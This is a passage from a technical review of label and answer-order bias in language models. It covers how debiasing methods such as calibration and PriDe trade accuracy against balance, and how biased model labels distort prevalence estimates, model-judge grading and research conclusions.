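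Across datasets, high accuracy was not a reliable sign of low bias. The base model was more accurate on yes–no questions than on exam questions, but its TVD was nearly three times as high on them. The correlation between accuracy and TVD across the ten datasets was only −0.38 for the base model and −0.41 for the tuned one, though ten datasets are too few for a precise figure and they differ in the number of options.

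### Frontier models

Measurements on the leading commercial models are narrower, and many of them concern positions or letters instead of meaningful labels. These models show little bias on tests where they make few errors. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test and found that shuffling the options had no meaningful effect. But GPT-5 answered 98.8% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 97.9%. The TVD can't exceed the error rate, so it was at most 0.012 for GPT-5 and 0.021 for Claude, and the test could hardly have detected a preference.

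*Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a similar limit in an experiment by Tamba, who tested four commercial models with every possible order of the options. Tamba could detect position bias only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

Label bias can be more visible on harder tasks. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions about videos. The small model Phi-3.5 chose the first option 4.3 percentage points too often and the last of six options 7.5 points too rarely, with a TVD of 0.12. GPT-5.6 Sol did not detectably favour the first option but still chose the last one 1.6 points too rarely.

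*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which uses meaningful labels, gives a clear example of a performance score hiding opposite preferences. Its questions about patient records have the answers Yes, No and two kinds of Indeterminate. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an F1 of 0.500 on the Indeterminate class abbreviated "amb".

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.455 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 1.22 |
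| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.647 | 0.407 | 0.500 | 0.63 |

The bias ratio, recall divided by precision, shows that GPT-5.6 Sol gave the label to more questions than belonged to the class, and Gemini gave it to fewer. The percentages imply that only about 27 of the 750 questions belonged to this class, so the ratios are rough.

Some tasks have no correct answer, so accuracy can't be used to judge bias. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models from three companies to choose between policies and randomised the order of the options in every run. On one set of two-option arms control scenarios, the GPT model chose the first option 38.2% of the time, Claude 45.3% and Gemini 50.1%. On another two-option set, all three were within 0.3 percentage points of an even split. The GPT model's preference for the second position therefore depended on the questions.

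Strong preferences for "Yes" or "No" also persist. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested 29 models, most of them open, on whether conclusions follow from statements with words such as "probably" and "might". Only nine models beat chance when each was scored by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose correct answer was "Yes" and the other on questions whose correct answer was "No".

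Changing the prompt can reverse the direction of a frontier model's errors. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 judge eligibility in 68 scenarios under an invented spacecraft certification law. In March 2026 it wrongly rejected seven eligible applicants and made no other errors. A prompt that told it to check each exemption independently reduced the wrongful rejections to four but led it to accept 20 ineligible applicants, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. Simpson and colleagues' company develops a competing system, which gives them an interest in finding such failures. When they repeated the test in April, the model's original error rate of 10% had fallen to 1.5%, so the March results may no longer apply.

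## Whether debiasing methods remove bias or only raise accuracy

Rewording a prompt can reverse a model's errors instead of removing them, so researchers have looked for more controlled ways to remove label bias. Most of these methods estimate how strongly the model favours each label and adjust its label probabilities to compensate, without changing the model or the prompt.

### How the corrections work

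The usual rule picks the label with the highest probability. Most corrections replace it with

$$\arg\max_{y \in Y} \; \frac{p(y \mid x, C)}{b(y)}$$

where b(y) is an estimate of the model's preference for label y. GPT-3, for example, put 0.618 on Positive and 0.382 on Negative for the review "N/A". If it gives a real review 0.55 for Positive and 0.45 for Negative, the corrected scores are 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the label changes to Negative. The methods differ mainly in where b(y) comes from.

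| Method | Source of the estimate | Gold labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Average probabilities on "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty text | None |
| Domain-context calibration | Average probabilities on 20 strings of random words from the test texts | None |
| Batch calibration | Average log-probabilities on a batch of real test texts | None |
| RBCorr | Average log-probabilities on about 100 real texts, equally many per class | For those texts |
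| Leave-one-out calibration | Average probabilities on the demonstrations in the prompt | For the demonstrations |
| PriDe | Letter probabilities on a few questions, each asked in several orders | None |
| Optimised class weights | A search for the weights that work best on labelled texts | Up to about 9,500 texts |

Reif and Schwartz proposed leave-one-out calibration. With eight demonstrations in the prompt, the method removes one so that the model can't copy its answer, has the model label that text using the other seven, and repeats this for each demonstration. It then averages the probabilities within each gold label and across labels, as BiasScore does.

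PriDe, the method of Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, separates a model's preference for an option's letter from its preference for the option's content. It runs the model on a question with the options in every rotation and averages each letter's log-probability. Each letter is paired with every option once, so any remaining difference between the letters' averages is the model's preference among letters. PriDe averages this preference over a small sample of questions and uses it to correct the model's predictions on all the others, which need only one run each.

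Lin and You search directly for the class weights that minimise the error rate plus a multiple of COBias. Each weight comes from a scale such as 1/30, 2/30, ..., 1. A third term rewards agreement between predicted and gold labels within each class. The program changes one weight at a time at random, keeps every improvement, and sometimes accepts a worse combination so that it doesn't get stuck.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead changes the model by training a small set of added parameters while the original ones stay fixed. Reif and Schwartz trained a separate set of these parameters for each task and prompt, using only 16 labelled examples.

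With two labels, dividing by b(y) only moves the cut-off, which reduces errors on one class and increases them on the other. The accuracy gain depends on how strong the bias was. In the signal detection model with two equal classes and a d′ of 1.35, the best possible accuracy is 75%. A bias that produces a TVD of 0.24 lowers accuracy by 6 points, one of 0.125 lowers it by 1.7 points, and one of 0.06 lowers it by only 0.4 points. Removing a small bias therefore barely raises accuracy, even though it changes the label totals by several percentage points.

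### Accuracy gains without bias reduction, and the reverse

The clearest evidence comes from Bhatt and Ivanova, who applied three corrections to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and reported accuracy and TVD separately. The table below covers their two entailment datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and the science and technology (STEM) questions from the MMLU exams. Each cell gives accuracy followed by TVD, calculated from the changes they published.

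| Dataset | No correction | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 49.0%, 0.333 | 60.7%, 0.304 | 53.3%, 0.190 | 54.4%, 0.111 |
| MNLI | 49.2%, 0.331 | 57.9%, 0.332 | 58.0%, 0.191 | 59.1%, 0.117 |
| STEM questions | 52.1%, 0.146 | 41.6%, 0.516 | 52.4%, 0.113 | 52.3%, 0.038 |
| Average of ten datasets | 61.9%, 0.216 | 63.2%, 0.283 | 68.4%, 0.112 | 68.9%, 0.053 |

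On MNLI, contextual calibration and batch calibration raised accuracy by almost the same amount, 8.7 and 8.8 points. But batch calibration lowered the TVD by 0.140, while contextual calibration barely changed it (+0.001).

On SNLI, contextual calibration raised accuracy more than RBCorr did (11.7 points against 5.4) but removed much less bias, reducing the TVD by 0.029 against RBCorr's 0.222. The surplus predictions counted by the TVD made up 65% of the model's errors before any correction, 77% after contextual calibration, and about 24% after RBCorr. Contextual calibration reduced the number of errors, but the remaining ones were more one-sided than before.

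The model must have started to use the label 2 on SNLI, because the TVD can't fall below 0.333 if a model never uses one of three equally common labels. Its answers were still almost as uneven as before, but the TVD doesn't show which labels it now overused, so we can't tell whether contextual calibration weakened the old preference a little or replaced it with a new one.

On the STEM questions the opposite happened, and RBCorr removed about three quarters of the TVD but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. This is roughly what one would expect if a moderate preference for certain letters mainly affects questions on which the model is close to guessing. Moving such guesses from one letter to another evens out the letter totals without making the guesses more accurate.

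Contextual calibration raised both average accuracy and average TVD across the ten datasets. Large accuracy gains on the yes–no and entailment tasks outweighed losses of 9.5 to 14.0 points on the exam questions, where the method made the model choose answer letters much less evenly.

Bhatt and Ivanova also compared RBCorr with published results for PriDe on four Llama 2 models. For three of them, the method that reduced RStd more raised accuracy less. For the 7-billion-parameter chat model, RBCorr cut RStd by 53% and PriDe by 41%, but accuracy rose by 2.5% with RBCorr and 9.6% with PriDe, relative to its starting value. The two sets of results come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

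### When a correction adds bias

RBCorr did not reduce bias in three of the cases in Bhatt and Ivanova's table, although they write that it did so for every model and dataset. The largest exception is the base Llama on social science questions, where the TVD rose from 0.038 to 0.078. When a model starts with almost no bias, errors in the estimate can easily exceed the bias.

RBCorr can also add bias when its estimate is perfect, because it equalises average log-probabilities, which doesn't necessarily equalise how often the model gives each answer. Suppose half of the "yes" items have log-odds of 6 in favour of "yes", the other half have log-odds of 1, and every "no" item has log-odds of −1. The model makes no errors. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items, the average is 1.25. Subtracting it moves the weaker "yes" items to −0.25, so the corrected model labels them "no". Dividing by average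 probabilities, as contextual and leave-one-out calibration do, is less sensitive to extreme values. Here it would shift the log-odds by only 0.27 and cause no errors.

Batch calibration also works less well on unbalanced data, because it doesn't use the gold labels. If 90% of a batch is harmless and the average log-odds of "harmless" are 3 on harmless texts and −3 on hateful ones, the average over the batch is 2.4. Subtracting this average causes every harmless text with log-odds below 2.4 to be classified as hateful. RBCorr avoids this by drawing the same number of texts from each class, but someone has to label the texts first.

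### Corrections rarely transfer

RBCorr produces one fixed number per label, so Bhatt and Ivanova could test whether a correction estimated in one setting works in another. They changed only the model, the prompt format or the dataset, and stayed within one model family and one type of question. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the TVD reduction achieved by a correction estimated in the new setting itself.

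| What changed | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy | Average change in TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 200 of 912 (22%) | +1.3 points | −0.025 |
| Model | 105 of 1,008 (10%) | −0.1 points | +0.030 |
| Prompt format | 65 of 624 (10%) | 0.0 points | +0.014 |

The success rates are hard to interpret where the target's own correction gained almost no accuracy, because the threshold for success, 80% of that gain, is then close to zero. The averages are clearer: a correction from another model or prompt left accuracy unchanged but made the answers slightly more uneven, so someone who checked only accuracy would have thought it harmless.

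A correction could also work when transferred from one setting to another but fail in the opposite direction. These results fit the earlier finding that the demonstrations alone can multiply a model's BiasScore. A correction is specific to one combination of model, prompt and task, so anyone who changes one of them should estimate it again.

### Results across hundreds of tasks

Reif and Schwartz tested contextual calibration, domain-context calibration, leave-one-out calibration and LoRA on their 279 tasks. Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all, and it made instruction-tuned models substantially more biased. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few or no demonstrations, but it mostly failed for instruction-tuned models given eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suspect that the calibration inputs, such as "N/A" or random words, are too unlike the well-formed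 requests that developers tune these models on.

Leave-one-out calibration, which uses real texts, clearly beat the other two calibration methods on performance, RSD and BiasScore with 8 or 16 demonstrations. Its RSD was still considerable, which Reif and Schwartz take to mean that the models remained biased on some tasks.

LoRA improved performance the most and also lowered RSD, but it raised BiasScore. Reif and Schwartz conclude that a subtler bias persists. Another explanation is that training may have made the models more confident, which can raise BiasScore without changing any answers, as can happen with instruction tuning. Either way, the result shows that a method can appear to reduce bias on one measure and increase it on another.

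*Beyond Generation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) repeated part of this comparison with newer models on 276 of the tasks. It also proposed synthetic data calibration, in which the model is given the demonstrations and generates 40 new texts of the same kind, which are then used to estimate its bias. Each cell gives F1, BiasScore and RSD.

| Correction | Llama 3 | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562, 0.098, 0.562 | 0.579, 0.122, 0.506 |
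| Contextual calibration | 0.581, 0.081, 0.496 | 0.583, 0.128, 0.509 |
| Domain-context calibration | 0.610, 0.060, 0.385 | 0.609, 0.109, 0.426 |
| Leave-one-out calibration | 0.654, 0.043, 0.275 | 0.662, 0.061, 0.259 |
| Synthetic data calibration | 0.663, 0.041, 0.257 | 0.667, 0.055, 0.234 |
| Synthetic data and leave-one-out | 0.668, 0.033, 0.227 | 0.674, 0.051, 0.228 |

For Llama 3, all three measures ranked the six rows in the same order, so choosing a correction by F1 alone would have selected the one that removed the most bias. This is good evidence that one can rank corrections by performance when averaging over hundreds of tasks. Reif and Schwartz likewise found that changes in bias after contextual and domain-context calibration were correlated with changes in performance.

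The one exception is contextual calibration on Qwen2, where F1 rose by 0.004 while BiasScore and RSD both got slightly worse. Wang and Liu nevertheless write that all the methods reduced bias. The differences are small enough to be noise, but an F1 score above the baseline doesn't guarantee less bias.

RSD is divided by accuracy, so higher accuracy lowers it, but this explains only a small part of the improvement. The F1 score used here equals accuracy when each text has one label. For Llama 3, leave-one-out calibration raised F1 by a factor of 1.16, which by itself would have lowered RSD from 0.562 to about 0.48. RSD fell to 0.275, so recall must have become much more even across labels.

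Wang and Liu also estimated Llama 3's preferences from a full set of real texts for each task, but RSD still averaged 0.194. Some of this probably comes from classes that are harder to recognise and from chance differences in small classes. Adjusting each label by a fixed factor also can't remove a preference that varies from text to text.

### Two ways to correct for option order

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe on multiple-choice questions with a method from Wei and colleagues. That method presents each question to the model twice, once with the options in the given order and once in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities and returns the option with the largest product.

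Reversing the order of four options swaps A with D and B with C. If a model adds 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6 to the log-probabilities of the options at A, B, C and D, the additions sum to 0 for each option over the two orders, and the preference disappears. If the model instead adds 0.4 at A and D and −0.4 at B and C, the additions sum to 0.8 for the outer options and −0.8 for the inner ones, so the preference remains. PriDe can remove either pattern because it estimates the bias for each letter separately.

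Both methods lowered RStd, measured over all rotations, from 0.064 to 0.036, but they did so in different ways. RStd depends on how often answers flip and how one-sided the flips are. PriDe made the flips less one-sided but barely changed their number, while combining the two orders removed about a third of them. The following averages are for questions with at least three options.

| | No correction | PriDe | Order and reverse | PriDe, then order and reverse |
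|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy range when the correct answers all move to one letter (points) | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the order | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in share of consistently wrong answers (points) | | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

PriDe narrowed the accuracy range almost as much as the other method, but it did not make the rankings between pairs of models more stable. Those rankings matter to anyone who uses a benchmark to decide which of two models is better.

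Combining the two orders also increased the share of questions on which a model chose the same wrong option in every rotation. The increase was 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. For about nine in ten of these questions, the wrong option had already been the model's most frequent choice, so the method mostly made existing errors consistent. Judged by the flip rate alone, each of these questions would count as an improvement.

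### Choosing weights for accuracy or for balance

Across seven classification tasks, Lin and You's weights raised accuracy and made it more even between classes for all three models they tested. For Llama-2-7B, average accuracy rose from 56.8% to 68.5% and COBias fell from 0.37 to 0.15. For the much weaker GPT-2-XL, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 54.4% and COBias fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

The averages hide tasks where COBias fell but accuracy barely rose or dropped. On the AGNews stories, Llama-2-7B's COBias fell from 0.14 to 0.01, while its accuracy rose only from 86.4% to 86.7%. On a two-label entailment task, the correction reduced GPT-2-XL's COBias from 0.82 to 0.07, but accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.8%. The model could barely tell the classes apart, and the correction spread its guesses more evenly between them. For Llama-2-13B with five demonstrations, accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions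 about medical research, fell by 10.5 points, while COBias fell from 0.52 to 0.10.

In 2025, Lin and colleagues extended the method so that it can also adjust a label by an amount that depends on the probability the model gave it. The same class can therefore be adjusted differently in different texts. These are the averages for Llama-2-13B, with accuracy followed by COBias.

| Demonstrations | No correction | Class weights | Extended method |
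|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.4%, 0.41 | 69.2%, 0.14 | 72.2%, 0.15 |
| Five | 63.9%, 0.39 | 71.9%, 0.10 | 74.8%, 0.15 |
| One per class | 61.9%, 0.26 | 70.7%, 0.08 | 74.7%, 0.13 |

The extended method was more accurate but less balanced in every setting, so whether it is an improvement depends on whether a user needs accuracy or balance.

The same paper includes a case where accuracy rose without debiasing. Lin and colleagues removed COBias from the objective and had the program optimise only the accuracy-related terms. On the drug interaction task, with one demonstration, accuracy rose from 7.2% to 82.9%, while COBias fell only from 0.46 to 0.40. A classifier that answers Negative for every text in this test set would have the same accuracy and COBias, so the optimised corrections had almost certainly produced such a classifier, or one very close to it.

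With COBias in the objective, accuracy was 52.9% and COBias was 0.16. This version did find some interactions, but only about a quarter of each kind, averaged over the three runs. In one run it correctly classified 81% of the Negative examples but only 6% to 13% of each of the other four classes. Rebalancing the labels couldn't make up for how poorly the model distinguished the classes.

### Training a model to ignore the order

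Training can target order effects directly. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) modifies GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The modified version groups the answers to five orderings of the same question and adds a reward for choosing the same content in every ordering.

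The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was trained both ways and tested on a short version of MMLU with the answer options in all 24 orders. Consistency is the share of orders in which the model gives its most frequent answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency | RStd | CKLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 68.9% | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 67.3% | 77.9% | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| With reward for consistency | 67.9% | 81.9% | 0.011 | 0.013 |

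Ordinary GRPO, which rewards correct answers, achieved nearly all of the accuracy gain but only a third of the reduction in RStd and none of the reduction in CKLD. The two trained models differed by 0.6 points in accuracy, so there would have been little reason to prefer the less biased one based on accuracy alone.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also applied PriDe to the untrained model on JudgeBench, where a model has to pick the better of two answers. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 49.1% and RStd fell from 0.216 to 0.107, both improvements. But the share of pairs on which the model picked the same answer in both orders fell from 34.8% to 16.2%. When its pick changed with the order, the model was right in exactly one of the two orders. Such pairs contributed 41.9 points of the 49.1% accuracy, and the model was right in both orders on only 7.2% of pairs.

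### When accuracy is enough

There is a reasonable case for judging corrections by accuracy, because most users want correct labels and a preference that causes no errors does them no harm. Forcing recall to be equal across labels can make a classifier worse, as it did on PubMedQA. Over large collections of tasks, the corrections that raised performance most also removed the most bias, with few exceptions. The bias measures also have faults, since a model that guesses evenly can get a low value.

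This argument holds if the test texts have the same mix of classes as the texts the user will classify, and if all errors are equally serious. On the drug interaction task, some errors are clearly worse than others. A system that never reports an interaction is useless for warning patients, even though no classifier in the comparison was more accurate. A correction that learns to favour a common label will also do badly on texts where that label is rarer.

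Accuracy is also a poor basis for choosing a method when the goal is to estimate how many items belong to each class, such as how many sentence pairs in SNLI contradict each other. Contextual calibration reached 60.7% accuracy on SNLI, 6.3 points higher than RBCorr, but at least 30% of its labels would have to change for the class totals to be right, compared with 11% for RBCorr.

Measuring bias alongside accuracy takes little extra work. The predictions and gold labels used to calculate accuracy also give the confusion matrix, from which readers can calculate the recalls, label shares and TVD before and after a correction. Only the flip rate needs extra runs, one for each additional ordering. Ok and colleagues recommend reporting the flip rate with positional skew and accuracy, because in their comparison each of the three showed a difference that the other two could have hidden.

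## What hidden label bias does to annotation and model judging

When a researcher counts labels to estimate how common a class is, missed texts and false alarms offset each other, so the error in the total is the difference between the two.

Suppose 100 of 2,000 posts are hateful, or 5%, and a classifier has a recall of 0.95 on both hateful and harmless posts, so its accuracy is 95%. It finds 95 of the hateful posts but also flags 5% of the 1,900 harmless ones, which is another 95. It therefore labels 190 posts hateful, or 9.5% of the total, almost double the true share.

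If p is the true share of a class, r₁ the recall on that class and r₀ the recall on everything else, the measured share q is

$$q = r_1\,p + (1 - r_0)(1 - p)$$

The first term counts the members of the class that the classifier finds, and the second counts its false alarms.

This classifier favours neither label when judged by equal recall. It overcounts hateful posts because there are many more harmless posts to misclassify. Label bias raises recall on one label and lowers it on the other, which can increase the overcount, remove it or turn it into an undercount. If all 100 errors were false alarms, hateful posts would appear to make up 10% of the set. If 50 were false alarms and 50 were missed hateful posts, the estimate would be correct. If all 100 were missed hateful posts, the classifier would find none. Accuracy would be 95% in all three cases.

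False alarms matter more when the class is rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the share of daily views that go to content that breaks its rules. By the paper's formula, if the true share is 0.1% and the model has a recall of 0.90 and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, the estimate would be 0.19%. If an update to the model doubled the false alarm rate to 0.2%, the estimate would rise to 0.29%, even though users saw no more harmful content.

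Comparisons between groups or over time are distorted less, provided both recalls stay the same. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that the difference between two groups is then multiplied by r₁ + r₀ − 1, which shrinks it but keeps its sign. In the example of hateful posts, this factor is 0.90. If the true share doubled from 5% to 10%, the measured share would rise from 9.5% to 14.0%. The measured rise of 4.5 percentage points is close to the true rise of 5, but it is a relative increase of only about 47%, when the true share increased by 100%.

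### Correcting the estimate

Anyone who knows both recalls can solve the formula for the true share:

$$p = \frac{q - (1 - r_0)}{r_1 + r_0 - 1}$$

For the hateful posts, (0.095 − 0.05)/0.90 gives 5% again. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to labels from language models. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that gives the label equally often to members and non-members of the class.

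Researchers have to estimate the recalls from hand-labelled texts, and they need many of them when a class is rare. If they check 200 harmless posts, the false alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the corrected share is 5% plus or minus about 3 points. Checking 2,200 randomly chosen posts would reduce the standard error of the corrected share to about 0.5 points, but counting the hateful posts among them would give a slightly more precise estimate of the share. The correction is therefore most useful when the same recalls apply to many samples, as they might in daily monitoring.

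Another method, PPI++, starts with the label's share of the hand-labelled sample. It then adjusts that share by a fraction of the difference between how often the model uses the label in the full set and in the sample. With 2,200 hand-labelled posts and a very large full set, the estimate's standard error would be about 0.35 points.

### When the correction fails

When J is close to 0, small errors in the recalls cause large errors in the corrected share. In Kotte's hate-speech sample, Mistral had a J of 0.345. It flagged 60.4% of the harmless tweets and labelled about 75% of all the tweets hateful. With the exact recalls, the correction returns the true share of 43%, but if the false alarm rate were estimated 5 points too low or too high, it would return 50% or 33% respectively.

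The corrected share can be negative if the measured share is lower than the false alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. In that study, GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 hand-checked pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these recalls to correct the results from 65,704 pairs. Because the hand-checked pairs produced only three false alarms, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. A measured share of 10% could then correspond to a true share between 1% and 11%.

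No correction can recover a class that the model never assigns. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge model that monitored transaction agents detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. If such a judge flags no failures, that is almost no evidence that failures are rare.

Recalls estimated on one set of texts may also be wrong for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to grade answers to biology exam questions by two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's grades made it look 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of recalls widened this false gap to 33.0 points. The judge was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma (J of 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38), so no single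 pair of recalls could be right for both.

Using a separate recall for each model gave a difference of −0.2 points, with an uncertainty interval from −64 to +53. PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points, three times the true size.

### Annotating Bengali comments

Pramanik and colleagues built MultiSoc-4D from more than 58,000 comments on six social media platforms, mostly in Bengali. They divided the comments among ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and had all four models label a shared 20%. Each comment received a topic, a sentiment, and a yes or no for hatefulness and for sarcasm. Human annotators labelled 500 comments using the same guidelines. The table shows how often the annotators and the models used some of the labels on these comments.

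| Label | Humans | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: Other | 291 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 169 |
| Sentiment: Neutral | 316 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 173 |
| Hateful: Yes | 46 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| Sarcasm: Yes | 35 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 33 |

Three of the models greatly overused the fallback labels "Other" and "Neutral". Pramanik and colleagues blame the instruction to annotators to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" in unclear cases. The models' prompt also included an instruction to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate. But Claude had the same instructions and used both "Other" and "Neutral" too rarely. The study didn't test a prompt without the fallback rule, so it can't show how much of the overuse comes from that rule.

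The paper's text gives average bias ratios (predicted count divided by human count) of 0.25 for sarcasm and 0.20 for hateful content, but the counts in the table give 0.39 and 0.30. The lower figures match the models' average recall, since the models missed 75% of the sarcastic comments and 80% of the hateful ones. Recall is lower than the bias ratio because humans had not flagged about a third of the comments that the models flagged.

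Accuracy hides nearly all of this bias. The published counts imply that the models averaged 92% accuracy on hatefulness and 94% on sarcasm, but answering "No" every time would score 91% and 93%.

Raw agreement between the models was misleading too. For sarcasm, the models all answered "No" on 96% of the comments. Four annotators who ignored the text and each answered "No" 99% of the time would do the same on about 96% of them. Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, was −0.001 for sarcasm, so the models agreed no more than chance would predict. For hatefulness, kappa was about 0.39, even though the models missed four fifths of the hateful comments. Kappa compares the models only with each other, so it can't detect a bias they share.

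Models trained on these labels learned the same bias. Pramanik and colleagues tested a trained Mistral 7B against the human labels for sarcasm and found an accuracy of 93% and a macro-F1 of 0.48, the same scores a classifier gets by always answering "No".

Correcting the counts doesn't give a reliable answer here. The models labelled 4.6% of the full dataset hateful. Their average J on the 500 comments was only 0.19, and the correction turns 4.6% into 19%, about twice the 9.2% that the humans found in their sample. Either the 500 comments have a different mix from the full dataset, or the models' recalls on those comments don't hold for the rest of it.

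Newer models also err in different directions. Dobi and colleagues compared several with a single human reviewer, using expert-labelled items from one of Pinterest's policy areas. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4.0 percentage points higher than the reviewer's, and its false alarm rate was 3.3 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14.0 points lower than the reviewer's, and its false alarm rate was 2.7 points lower. If these differences held for ordinary content, the two models' estimates of the share of content in a class would be about 6 points apart when the true share is 1%.

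### Models that judge other models

"Correct" and "incorrect" are labels too, so a language model that grades another model's answers can favour one of them. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students and then judged each other's feedback. Experts had checked the feedback from six models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

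A judge with recalls of exactly 0.96 and 0.25 would be 91% accurate on this material, while one that accepted everything would be 92.5% accurate. The first judge's J is only 0.21, so it would make the models it grades look almost equally good. The experts judged 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback valid and 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's. This judge would rate 93.2% and 95.0% as valid, reducing the gap from 8.9 points to 1.9.

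Having the judges vote helps only partly, because more than a quarter of the invalid feedback was accepted by all 14. Jain and colleagues instead estimated each judge's recalls from the expert labels for five models and used those recalls to correct the sixth model's score. Their largest error averaged 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule. The correction assumes that a judge's recalls are the same for every model it grades, which was false for Fiedler's biology questions.

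Judges based on current models make far fewer errors on some tasks, but the errors can still be one-sided. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 combinations of ten models, different prompts and levels of reasoning effort. Each judge saw 600 difficult exam questions with the reference answer and an answer by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy was between 92.7% and 98.3%. On the 124 questions where nearly all the judges agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra erred only by rejecting correct ones. Gemini's leniency may be a preference for answers from its own model family.

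More detailed prompts hardly changed accuracy, but they cut the share of errors that were wrongful acceptances from 81% to 52%. At the average accuracy of 96.5%, this would reduce the overestimate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from about 2.2 points to 0.2. One weakness of the study is that the gold labels for most questions came from the judges' own near-unanimous votes, so a mistake that almost all the judges made would count as correct.

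Judges seem to be lenient more often than strict. In *OSReward* (2026), judges of computer-use agents wrongly accepted three failed runs for every successful run they wrongly rejected, and even the strongest judges had a ratio of about two to one. GPT-5.2 was among the stricter judges. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), by contrast, a judge model that graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. It agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time, but it marked 62.1% of the answers correct, while the human graders marked 72.0% correct.

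### Research conclusions drawn from model-made labels

Social scientists often use labels to test whether two groups differ, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 37 annotation tasks from published research and had 18 models produce 13 million labels for them. They tested 2,361 such hypotheses, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

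Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. This figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. With GPT-4o's labels, the researchers found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a significant difference, the researchers missed it 32% of the time and found one in the opposite direction 4% of the time.

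If a model has the same recall for each class in both groups, its errors shrink real differences, which explains some of the misses, but they don't create false ones. False differences arise when the bias varies between groups. Suppose 10% of the sentences in each of two sets of 1,000 belong to a class, and a model finds 90% of them in both. If it wrongly flags 2% of the other sentences in the first set and 6% in the second, the class appears to make up 10.8% of one set and 14.4% of the other. This difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.015), although the true shares are equal and the model's accuracy is 95%. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that models differ in their errors, so the size and direction of the distortion depend on which model the researcher chooses.

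High F1 scores gave limited protection against wrong conclusions in Baumann and colleagues' experiments. On one task, model labels with an F1 of 93% led to wrong conclusions half the time. For several models and tasks, the model labels also did worse than human labels with enough random errors added to match their F1, which suggests that the direction of the errors contributed to the problem. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation errors can distort an analysis even when accuracy and agreement are high.

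In their 31% figure, Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong whenever the two analyses fall on different sides of the significance threshold, even if their estimates are nearly the same. Errors were most common close to that threshold. The models they tested are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. But the researchers removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than ordinary research.

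### When the bias changes no decision

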